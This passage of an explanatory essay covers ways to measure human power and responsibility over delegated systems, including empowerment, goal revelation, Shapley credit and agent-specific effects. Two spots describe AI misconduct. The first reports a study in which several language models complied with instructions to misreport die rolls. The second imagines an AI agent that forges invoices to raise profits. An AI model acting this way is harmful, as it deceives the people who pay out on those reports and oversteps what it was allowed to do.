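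That is why the rate has to be more than 3 bits. Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018) that if every message has the same number of options, the smallest number needed to stabilize the system is the growth factor, rounded down, plus one. Here that is nine options, or 3.17 bits a week, about 165 bits a year. If no disturbance is larger than one unit, nine options keep the error within 9 units of the target, and sixteen keep it within 2.

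If an error less than doubles at each step, a single yes-or-no message per step is enough to control it. Kostina and colleagues note that many real systems are in this range. In their method, the message usually reports only which side of the target the system is on. Occasionally it reports whether the error is still within the expected limits. If it isn't, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again. A fixed delay doesn't change the minimum message size, although it gives the error longer to grow before a correction arrives.

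These figures help to explain why supervisory control has a fast loop and a slow one. Controlling an error that doubles every tenth of a second takes more than 10 bits a second, so it makes sense to leave that to a computer beside the machine. An error that doubles every month takes little more than 1 bit a month to control, which a distant and busy supervisor can easily provide.

The supervisor must also be able to see the error. The original theorem assumed perfect measurements and a link with a limited data rate. Li and colleagues proved that the same threshold applies to the measurements themselves. If a display gives less information than the unstable errors generate, no controller can keep those errors bounded, even with a faster link. Meeting the threshold may not be enough, because some kinds of measurement noise can raise the sufficient rate.

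### Precision and targets

Stability only means that the error doesn't grow without limit, and a user may want much more than that. The theorem also gives no useful minimum for a system that settles down by itself but keeps getting knocked off course. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that covers both cases. The controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the controller were switched off.

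Their simplest example is a system that switches at random between two states. If it switches once a week on average, keeping it in the right state 70 percent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits a week. The minimum is 2.5 bits a week for 90 percent and 6.5 for 99 percent, and it rises without limit as the target approaches 100 percent. Loose control can take very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria find their way towards food using about a hundredth of a bit per second.

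None of these results depends on who chose the target. Keeping the water in a reservoir near 10 metres takes as many bits as keeping it near 12, provided that errors grow equally fast at both levels. Choosing between 10 and 12 takes one more bit, which someone sends once. That bit isn't part of the weekly corrections, but it sets the level they are all meant to maintain. A target can have so much leverage, meaning a large change in outcomes for the number of bits in the choice, because the measurements, corrections and pumps are already in place and would have worked just as well for the other target.

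The choice has a large effect because of those existing arrangements, and only as long as they respond to the person who made it. That control can end abruptly. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic sequences, and used a controller that made small adjustments to hold the sequence near an unstable point from step 50 to step 150. The chaotic movement returned as soon as they switched off the controller.

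A delegate can also drift away from what the delegator wants. If the gap behaves like an unstable mode and doubles every month, the data-rate theorem applies to the delegator too. To control the gap, the delegator needs more than one bit of information about it each month and a way to act on that information, and choosing the right system on the first day provides neither. The person who set the reservoir's level to 10 metres keeps their influence only if they would notice the water settling at 11 and could still use the pumps to correct it.

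## What can be measured instead of the number of options?

The switch on a radio controls whether there is sound, and the dial controls which station you hear. The philosopher James Woodward used this example in 2010 to show that causes of the same effect can differ in kind. As Ferreira Ruiz (2021) explains in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for*, the dial gives you fine control over what you hear because each position brings in a different station. The switch has to be on for you to hear any station, but you can't use it to choose one.

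The director who chooses the benefits agency's system has coarse control, something like the switch, while the caseworker who decides 5,000 applications by hand has very fine control, like a dial. Counting bits measures how fine the control is, but we need other measures to find out how much a choice changes or whether it gets anyone what they want.

### How finely a cause controls

Causal specificity is how finely different settings of a cause map onto different effects. Philosophers of biology use the idea to debate whether DNA has a special role among the many causes of an organism's development. If you change a DNA sequence, the cell makes a correspondingly different molecule of RNA. If you change the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, the process mostly slows down or stops. The cell needs both, but the DNA sequence is a more specific cause of which RNA the cell makes.

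Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on this:

specificity = I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

C is the cause and E is the effect. The hat on C means somebody sets the cause from outside instead of waiting for it to vary by itself. This matters because, as with the barometer, shared information doesn't prove influence. Suppose the director tends to choose the stricter system in years when many unfounded applications arrive. The number of rejections would then carry information about which system was running, even if both systems made identical decisions. Simoes (2024) warns that reading standard information measures causally can mislead people in this way.

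For a radio with 20 stations and 20 equally likely dial positions, the dial's specificity is 4.32 bits when the radio is on and zero when it is off. The switch never has more than 1 bit of its own, but it determines whether the dial has any influence. A director can control a caseworker's influence in the same way. If one of the two available systems overwrote every decision made by hand, the director could reduce the caseworker's 5,000 bits to zero by choosing it.

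Griffiths and colleagues also show that specificity isn't well defined until you say how likely each setting of the cause is. One option is to treat all settings as equally likely. Another is to use the probabilities that give the highest score, as empowerment does. With those probabilities, the bit counts for the director and the caseworker stay the same.

Even as a measure of fineness, the number of bits can be almost the same for a few positions that all do something different and many positions that mostly do the same thing. Ferreira Ruiz compares three car radios. The first has 20 dial positions for 20 stations. The second, in a small village, has 4 positions for 4 stations. The third has 20 positions, but 12 play the same programme of Genesis songs, 3 play the same country music and only 5 play something unique. If the driver is equally likely to choose any position, the first radio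 scores 4.32 bits, the second 2 bits and the third 1.93 bits.

Ferreira Ruiz concludes that specificity mixes the number of possibilities with how closely causes and effects correspond, and that neither implies the other. An on-off switch has only two settings, but each has exactly one effect, so it could count as either the least specific kind of cause or the most. The director's single bit is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from a choice between two different systems, or from a menu of four made up of two pairs of identical systems.

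### How much a choice changes

An effect-size measure compares what would happen under one option with what would happen under another, however few options there are. If the results are uncertain, this means comparing two probability distributions. A common way to do it is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under the two options. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the most that the choice can change the probability of any event. If one route gives a rover a 99 percent chance of arriving safely and another gives it 90 percent, the distance is 0.09.

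This measure is nearly useless for the benefits agency. If the outcome is the full record of the year's decisions, system A is certain to produce one record and system B another, so the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if they disagreed on only one application, because the formula doesn't measure how different two outcomes are. The caseworker's choice between approving everyone and rejecting everyone also scores 1.

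The earth mover's distance avoids this problem. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. Calculating it requires a measure of how far apart any two outcomes are, such as the number of applications on which two records differ. By that measure, the director's options are 200,000 apart and the caseworker's two extremes are 5,000 apart.

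When systems A and B are both deterministic, measuring the earth mover's distance is the same as counting the disputed applications. The two measures differ when chance plays a part. Suppose both systems decided every application by tossing a fair coin. Any two runs would disagree on about half of the applications, but the earth mover's distance would be zero, because every applicant has the same chances whichever system the director chooses.

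You can also choose some quantity V that matters, such as money, and calculate the difference in its expected value:

ΔV = E[V | A] − E[V | B]

E[V | A] is the average value of V if the director chooses system A. Suppose every approval pays 1,000 euros, and system A would approve 600,000 of the 995,000 applications decided automatically, while system B would approve only 400,000, because A approves all of the disputed applications and B rejects them. The director's choice then changes spending by 200 million euros, while the caseworker can change it by at most 5 million. The director's leverage is 200 million euros per bit, which is 200,000 times the caseworker's 1,000 euros per bit.

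The difference in expected value can be zero even when the distance between outcomes is large. Suppose system A approved one half of the disputed applications and system B approved the other half. Spending would be the same under both, so the difference in expected value would be zero, but 200,000 people would get a different answer depending on which system was used. Both figures are therefore worth reporting.

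Both also depend on the director's other options. If the only alternative to system A were a near-copy that disagreed with it on 1,000 applications, the choice would move at most 1 million euros, less than the caseworker could move. Adding a system that rejects everyone would triple the director's maximum to 600 million euros, even if no director would ever choose it.

The caseworker's 5 million is inflated for a similar reason, because it assumes someone who might approve every file or reject every file. If two conscientious caseworkers would disagree on 5 percent of the files, replacing one with the other would change 250 decisions and at most 250,000 euros. Comparing the director with the caseworker is fair only if the options considered for each are about equally realistic.

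### The clerk who lost a letter

A person can have a large effect on an outcome without steering it. Suppose the finance ministry will pay for the 200,000 disputed benefits only if the agency returns a signed letter by Friday. A clerk accidentally drops the letter behind a filing cabinet, and 200,000 people go without their money. Losing the letter instead of posting it changes the total paid by 200 million euros, the same as the difference between the director's two systems.

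Calculating the expected value before the accident helps a little. If a careful clerk loses one letter in a million and a careless one loses one in ten thousand, being careless with this letter costs about 20,000 euros on average. This figure reasonably measures how much the carelessness put at risk, but it doesn't measure steering, because the careless clerk wasn't trying to bring about any particular level of spending.

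Counting bits doesn't distinguish the clerk from the director either. The clerk could have posted the letter or hidden it, so the clerk's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as the director's.

The result of the director's choice depends on what the director wants. A director who wanted to spend less would have chosen system B, whereas the clerk would have lost the letter regardless of how much they wanted to spend. Measuring this difference requires working out what would happen under each goal a person might have.

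### Power as the ability to attain goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define power in terms of goals. They want AI systems to protect people's power without having to find out what each person wants, so they consider a wide range of goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world in which that person would have what they wanted.

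For each goal g and current state s, Heitzig and Potham calculate a capability C(s, g):

- If the goal already holds in s, the capability is 1.
- If everything has ended and the goal doesn't hold, it is 0.
- Otherwise, it is γ times the average capability over the states that could come next.

The discount γ is slightly less than 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for a little less. With no discount, capability is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it. The average depends on a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, and the model can include their mistakes.

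In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a machine does either A or B on command. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and γ is 0.99. If the machine obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.89 for either goal. If it asks for confirmation and starts again whenever the two answers differ, capability rises to 0.96. Asking for confirmation a second time would lower it slightly because of the extra delay. A machine that maximised the person's empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, since channel capacity does not account for human mistakes.

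Power combines these capabilities across all the goals on the list:

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent reduces how much a goal adds to that power if it is only sometimes attainable. Suppose the director has two goals, high and low spending, but understands the two systems so poorly that they pick the right system only three times in four. Squaring 0.75 for each goal and adding gives 1.125, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 0.17, so the director has 0.17 bits of power instead of 1. A director who has no idea which system does what would have −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham like that an outcome decided by pure chance is as far below zero as one decided entirely by the person is above it.

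The logarithm is used because power should add up across unrelated parts of life. If you can attain any of 4 goals at work and any of 8 at home, and the two don't affect each other, you can attain any of 32 combinations. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so 2 bits at work and 3 bits at home make 5 bits.

Under this definition, adding options can reduce a person's power. Suppose the director is 20 times as likely to choose the system that suits their goal as any other given system. With 19 systems to choose from, they choose the right one about half the time and have 2.4 bits of power, the most they can have with any number of systems. With 100 systems they have 1.5 bits, and with 1,000 their power is below zero because they would hardly ever choose the right one. Their empowerment would keep rising as long as each new system gave a different result.

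### What attaining goals implies about influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how goal revelation links this kind of power to empowerment. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of events that follows. It measures how much an observer who saw only the events could learn about what the person wanted. It is zero for the clerk's accident, because the letter would have gone missing whatever the clerk wanted.

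The theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

Each inequality has its own reason.

1. Imagine an observer who guesses that the person's goal was whichever one came true. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so the events must reveal a good deal about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits. With two goals that people attain nine times in ten, the observer is wrong at most one time in ten, and the floor is 0.53 bits.
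2. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The events therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the actions contribute to the events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure this contribution with directed information, which counts how much the actions help to predict each new state but leaves out the effect of the states on the actions. For example, people who carry umbrellas when it rains act in a way that matches the weather, but they don't influence it.
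3. Empowerment is the maximum of this contribution over all patterns of behaviour, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

The floor assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no sequence of events satisfies two of them at once. With two or more goals, the floor rises with the person's power, so increasing that power also raises the minimum amount that events reveal about what the person wanted.

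The reverse doesn't hold, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of irrelevant switches shows. A person has three steps to enter one of four rooms, each a possible goal. The assistant can make either the doors or a board of seven switches respond to the person, but not both.

| What the assistant makes work | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
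| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | All four |

At the board, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait, so they have eight options, or 3 bits, at each of three steps. With working doors, they can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay outside, which allows only 13 sequences. Adding more switches or steps would increase the board's lead in empowerment without limit.

Goal revelation can also be high when people never get what they want. Suppose an interface lets a person choose between two goals and works nine times in ten, and its failures look the same for both goals. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each choice produces the other result, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because the events identify the person's goal just as well. But the person never attains that goal, and the floor drops to zero.

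At the benefits agency, this would be like swapping the labels on systems A and B. The director could learn to ask for the opposite, as with the lamp switch that fails every time, but the control is useless while they believe the labels.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show why a person with few options can express only a little of what they want. If a hundred different goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, observing the behaviour gives at most one bit of information about the goal. A director might choose system A whether they want to help pensioners, reduce fraud or shorten waiting times. The outcome wouldn't show which goal the director had, and the system might serve some of these goals badly.

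Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments to compare the measures on examples that were not designed to make them differ. Each environment contained 50 situations in which a person chose among eight actions that could lead to five outcomes. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The same situation was best by both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and by both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 percent.

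Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this level of agreement to a coin flip, but picking at random from 50 situations would produce a match only 2 percent of the time. On average, the situation with the most goal revelation was in the 98th percentile for empowerment. So the measures often lead to similar choices in a random world. However, the simulation made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and no interface was scrambled. Real software has many settings that nobody cares about, and a designer who wanted to raise users' empowerment could easily add more.

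### Estimating goal revelation from usage records

The floor based on capability is hard to measure in practice, because it depends on what people would do if they had goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another lower limit, the satisfaction floor, that anyone with suitable records of a system's use can estimate. It needs two averages: P, the fraction of interactions in which the person's goal comes true, and K, the number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If there are N goals on the list, then q = K/N is how often a goal would come true by chance. The limit is

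goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q))

Unlike the other floor, this one allows goals to overlap, though it still assumes that people are equally likely to have any of them.

For example, suppose people ask an AI agent for eight kinds of result, and each finished job satisfies one of the eight on average. A person's goal would then be satisfied by chance one time in eight. If the agent delivers what the person wanted in 80 percent of jobs, the floor is 1.72 bits out of a possible 3. If an update reduces that success rate to 50 percent, the floor falls to 0.60 bits.

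Under this calculation, a user who writes one instruction and leaves the rest to the agent contributes as much as one who directs every step, provided both get what they wanted. That makes the calculation better suited to supervisory control than a count of the user's actions.

The estimate requires someone to record what each person was trying to do and which goals the result satisfied. A success rate well below chance also produces a positive floor, because consistently missing a goal also gives information about it. In the example, an agent that never delivered the right result would still score 0.19 bits, so evaluators need to check that P is higher than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against rewarding a system for its score, since that would corrupt the measurement. Because P and K are averages over many interactions, the floor can't be used to assess a director who chooses a system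 once.

### Which goals count

Goal-based power distinguishes useful choices from useless ones, but it is still a logarithm of the number of attainable goals. If every possible record of the agency's decisions counts as a goal, the director and the caseworker each get the same score as they did under empowerment, and the scores again don't reflect the size of the director's effect.

The ranking can reverse if the goals are coarser. The following figures hold if system A is running when the caseworker decides, everyone else's decisions stay the same, and both people know how to get what they want.

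| What counts as a goal | Director's power | Caseworker's power |
|---|---|---|
| Any exact record of the year's decisions | 1 bit | 5,000 bits |
| Total approvals within a band of 1,000 | 1 bit | 2.6 bits |
| Total approvals within a band of 10,000 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| More or fewer than 500,000 approvals | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The rows differ only in the width of the bands, which reflects how precisely someone is assumed to care about the total. System A approves 600,000 applications, so the caseworker can move the total from 600,000 to 605,000. That range touches six bands of 1,000 but only one band of 10,000. The director's score stays at 1 bit in every row because each system puts the total in a different band.

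Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem. Some goals come in many more variations than others, and some are much broader, so whoever draws up the list can distort the score. As one alternative, they consider treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a list. But this leads back to the top row of the table, because power is then roughly the same as empowerment if the results of a choice are certain.

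When goals overlap, measured power can also be positive for someone who has no influence. Suppose an applicant has a list of possible goals for the agency, and system A satisfies eight of them whatever the applicant does. Each of those eight has a capability of 1, so the applicant has 3 bits of power over a system they can't affect. Goal revelation would correctly be zero, because the same goals come true whether or not the applicant is pursuing them, so it makes sense to calculate it alongside power.

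Heitzig and Potham also mention that the sum over goals could give more weight to those a person is more likely to have. At the agency, the choice of weights would determine whether the director or the caseworker scores higher. Suppose 99 percent of the weight is on having more or fewer than 500,000 approvals, split equally between the two, and 1 percent is on the exact contents of the caseworker's 5,000 files. The director can attain 99 percent of the goals by weight. The caseworker can attain 50.5 percent, nearly all of it from the approvals goal that system A meets whatever the caseworker does. If the two weights are swapped, the director can attain only about 1 percent and the caseworker 99.5 percent.

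A finance minister would probably choose the weights that favour the director. An applicant cares about a single decision, so to them the powerful person is whoever determines it. That person is the director for 200,000 applicants and the caseworker for 5,000. Counting applicants this way brings back the 40-to-1 ratio, but assumes that every applicant's goal matters equally.

The lost letter suggests a way to combine goals with effect size: compare two goals the same person might have had, rather than two actions, and measure how much the outcome differs between them. Spending is 200 million euros higher when the director wants it high than when the director wants it low. For the caseworker the difference is at most 5 million, and for the clerk it is zero. If someone has swapped the labels on the two systems, the director's figure becomes minus 200 million, because spending is then lower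 when the director wants it high. The result still depends on which goals and units you choose. In euros the director's figure is the largest, but the director's choice of system makes no difference to someone who cares only about the 5,000 files on the caseworker's desk.

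## How much of the result belongs to the delegator, and how much to the delegate?

The director of the benefits agency can change 200,000 decisions only because somebody built system A. As with the switch that moves 1,000 doors, counting bits doesn't determine how the builders and the person making the choice should share the credit. Several rules for dividing it exist, and they give different answers for the agency.

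### Dividing 200,000 decisions

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. Suppose the director chose system A and the agency would otherwise have run system B. Without the director's choice, 200,000 applicants would have received a different decision. The same 200,000 would also have received a different decision without the builders' work, because system A would not have existed. The director and the builders therefore each get credit for all 200,000 cases, which counts every case twice.

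Each figure correctly measures what that party could have prevented, but it is a mistake to add them. If you want shares that add up, you can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To calculate it, you suppose that the parties arrive one at a time and credit each with whatever changes when they arrive. If the director arrives first, nothing changes until the builders come, so the builders get credit for all 200,000 cases. In the reverse order, the director gets credit for all of them. Averaging the two orders gives each party 100,000.

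The split is equal because neither party can change anything alone. Effort and skill don't affect it, but the choice of whom to count as a party does. If one firm wrote the software and another supplied data the software needs, there are three indispensable parties and the director's share falls to 66,667, even though the director made the same choice.

The but-for test has another problem when more people contribute than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, changing any single vote leaves the result the same, so no voter gets any credit. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how far each vote was from being decisive:

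degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1)

A voter's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the result depended on that voter. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make it 6–5, and one more switch would then change the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. It would be 1/501 after a 1001–0 vote, and 1 for each of the winner's supporters after a 5–4 vote. If a committee of eleven had unanimously chosen system A, each member's degree of responsibility would be 1/6, even though the committee's choice would change as many decisions as the director's.

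*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with the NESS test, a related solution from law. Under that test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Any six of the eleven votes were sufficient, so every voter counts as a cause, but the test doesn't assign degrees of responsibility.

Now suppose two firms offer identical copies of system A and the director buys from one of them. If that firm had offered nothing, the director would have bought the other's copy, so neither firm passes the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the rock that arrives first breaks it. The first child has a degree of 1/2, because the breakage would have depended on that throw if the other child hadn't thrown. The other child has a degree of 0. Treating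 the firms like the children gives these results:

| Situation | Party | Cases under but-for test | Shapley share | 1/(N + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Director | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| One supplier | Supplier | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Two suppliers | Director | 200,000 | 133,333 | 1 |
| Two suppliers | Firm that made the sale | 0 | 33,333 | 1/2 |
| Two suppliers | Rival firm | 0 | 33,333 | 0 |

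The Shapley value credits the rival firm with 33,333 cases even though it sold nothing, because it could have done the same thing as the firm that did. Degrees of responsibility avoid this, but they don't divide the result into shares. The director and a sole supplier each have a degree of 1, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to almost 2. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that Chockler and Halpern designed their measure to compare different situations, whereas a Shapley-style value compares the parties within one situation.

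Like a count of bits, the degree of responsibility leaves out how much changed. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement. In their example, President Truman was clearly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether his decision was wrong also requires considering what else he could have done.

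Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A director who had good reason to believe there was a 10 percent chance that system A would refuse eligible widows would also have a degree of blame of 1/10 if it did, and a higher one if a proper test would have revealed the problem.

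Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) states that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But Douer and Meyer did not use it when they developed ResQu, partly because people and machines mostly respond to each other rather than contributing separately as voters do.

### Effects that pass through someone else's response

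An action can change a result mainly by changing what somebody else does. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. Suppose the AI suggests treatment C and the patient dies, but the patient would probably have survived if the AI had suggested treatment E. That isn't enough to blame the AI, because suggesting E might have helped only because the clinician would have disliked it and overridden it.

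Their method isolates the part of the effect that passes through the clinician:

1. Work out what the clinician would do if the AI suggested E.
2. Work out what happens when the AI suggests C.
3. Construct a mixed case in which the AI suggests C but the clinician acts as they would have acted after E. Any other agents act as they do when the AI suggests C.
4. Subtract the chance of survival in step 2 from the chance in the mixed case.

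For example, suppose patients survive 50 percent of the time with C, 60 percent with E and 90 percent with a treatment F that only the clinician would think of. The clinician always accepts C but replaces E with F half the time. Then 50 percent of patients survive when the AI suggests C, and 75 percent, the average of 60 and 90, survive when it suggests E. The total effect of suggesting E instead of C is therefore 25 percentage points.

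In the mixed case, the clinician steps in with F half the time, and the other patients get C. Overall, 70 percent survive. The clinician-specific effect is 20 points. The other 5 points come from E, which is 10 points better than C but reaches only half the patients. Someone who saw only the 25-point total would greatly overestimate how good a treatment E is.

Over several rounds of treatment, the mixed case has to include the clinician's reactions to the patient's condition. A simpler method from causal analysis traces the clinician's response while holding the patient's early progress and the AI's later suggestions fixed. If a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical, this method would always show no effect passing through the clinician, even if the AI's first suggestion determined whether the patient became critical.

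Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated up to 20 rounds of treatment. In cases that ended badly, they looked for single actions that, if changed, would have given at least an 80 percent chance of success. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, close to 40 percent of the AI's actions of this kind had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. In those cases, the clinician's changed behaviour alone would have rescued most patients, even with the AI's original suggestion. The clinician was simulated too, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

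Applying the method to real records is harder, because nobody can observe what the same clinician would have done for the same patient after a different suggestion. The method infers the hidden factors that could have produced the recorded events, then replays the case with the other suggestion. It assumes that those factors push each decision in a consistent direction along some known ordering, and the estimates can be far off if the ordering is wrong.

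At the benefits agency, the method could distinguish between applications decided differently because system A differs from system B and those decided differently because caseworkers reacted to A's recommendations. If you count the system itself as an agent, the director's whole effect on the automated decisions passes through it. Tracing the effect this way doesn't determine who should get the credit, which Triantafyllou and colleagues leave for later work.

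### Does a free delegate break the chain?

A clinician can refuse a suggestion, unlike a thermostat, which follows its setting. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that this freedom matters because a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person breaks the causal chain that leads back to the first. In one of their examples, a person throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to go out, somebody else deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The forest would have survived if either person had not acted, but Hart and Honoré hold that only the second person caused it to burn down.

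An older legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts personally, which seems to imply the opposite. A company has to honour a contract that it authorised an agent to sign. An employer usually has to compensate people an employee carelessly injures on the job, even though the employee was free to be careful.

The two principles conflict less than they seem to. The person with the petrol wasn't acting for the smoker or together with them. Hart and Honoré treat orders, threats and bribes separately, because giving someone a reason to act is a way of getting things done through them. They also accept that the act of a small child or a deceived adult doesn't break the causal chain. The maxim has limits too, since employers are not usually liable for what employees do purely for their own purposes. It also determines who has to pay rather than how much each party contributed, so an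 employer with an excellent safety record may have to pay for an accident it did almost nothing to cause.

A caseworker who rejects eligible applicants out of spite would break the causal chain back to the director, while a program that applies a fixed rule would not. AI agents that work out their own methods are harder to classify. They do things nobody specified, but it is disputed whether they act freely in Hart and Honoré's sense.

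It is easier to find out whether the delegate would have acted differently if the delegator had wanted something else. If so, the delegator determined the aim, even if the delegate devised every step. If the delegate would have done the same thing under any instructions, the delegator can take credit or blame only for starting the work or failing to stop it.

A delegator can steer by replacing a delegate as well as by instructing one. System A would never have changed its decisions to suit the director, but a director with a different goal would have chosen system B. If an error in the population register made both systems refuse the same 1,000 eligible applicants, the director would not have steered those refusals, because they would have happened under any goal that either system could serve. The director might still deserve blame for not having the register checked.

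### Vague instructions and dishonest results

A delegator can also get a result without describing it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a task in which people privately see ten die rolls and report them. They earn one US cent per point reported, so reporting a six every time earns the most.

In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. Some delegators wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of training examples, which contained accurate reports, only sixes, or some reports that were too high. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

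| How the participant reported | Most information the participant could supply | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ten rolls personally | 25.8 bits | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll | 15.5 bits | About 75% |
| Chose example data | 1.6 bits | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 2.8 bits | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did so with each method, and honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study. Being forced to use a machine therefore probably did not cause the dishonesty.

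The number of options could explain part of the difference. Someone who set the dial at random would pick "maximize accuracy" one time in seven, which is close to the 15 percent who were honest. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting participants into honest and dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to tell the machine how. If that is right, it would be a mistake to hold delegators less responsible just because their instructions were vague, because people could then reduce their share of responsibility by being less specific and still get the same money. A participant who turned the dial to profit didn't specify any of the false reports, but would have got honest ones by turning it to accuracy. The reports depended on what the participant wanted, so the dishonesty belongs to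 the participant even though the machine worked out the details.

This argument is weaker when the delegator couldn't have known what the machine would do. In a separate check, most people correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set of examples would behave, so participants probably knew what they were choosing. But a manager who tells an AI agent to raise profits and then finds that it forged invoices may have had no reason to expect that. The manager would then be less to blame, though their blame would increase if they gave the same instruction again.

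In a third study, which compared human and machine delegates, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language and recruited 975 others to carry them out. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time. Humans were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying.

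A human who cheats on request had a real chance to refuse, so it makes sense for them to share the blame. A model that almost always complies is closer to an instrument, which leaves more of the blame with the person who wrote the instruction. Some of the blame may also belong to the developers. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Köbis and colleagues reduced their cheating by adding warnings. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls and appeared at the end of the user's instructions. A developer who could have prevented the cheating and didn't is in a similar position to the builders of system A.

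### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

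Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* names Tianyi Peng as the researcher who directed the Claude agents. Peng set out to test Claude on Fermat's Last Theorem and occasionally told the agents what to work on next. Anthropic quotes two of these instructions: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics a human wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, looked for false ones, and abandoned approaches that didn't work.

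The largest human decision may have been to change how the agents worked together by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had helped to design. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after the switch. The platform keeps a map of which statements depend on which others, so each agent can see what still needs proving. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which users launch "missions" and AI agents contribute the proofs. The agents could also build on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7 percent of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore overstates slightly when it calls the platform the only difference between failure and success.

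People also decided when the work was finished. Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, so its "proved" label didn't guarantee that the whole proof fitted together. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, built them as a single project and ran two independent checking programs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, also compiled and checked the code.

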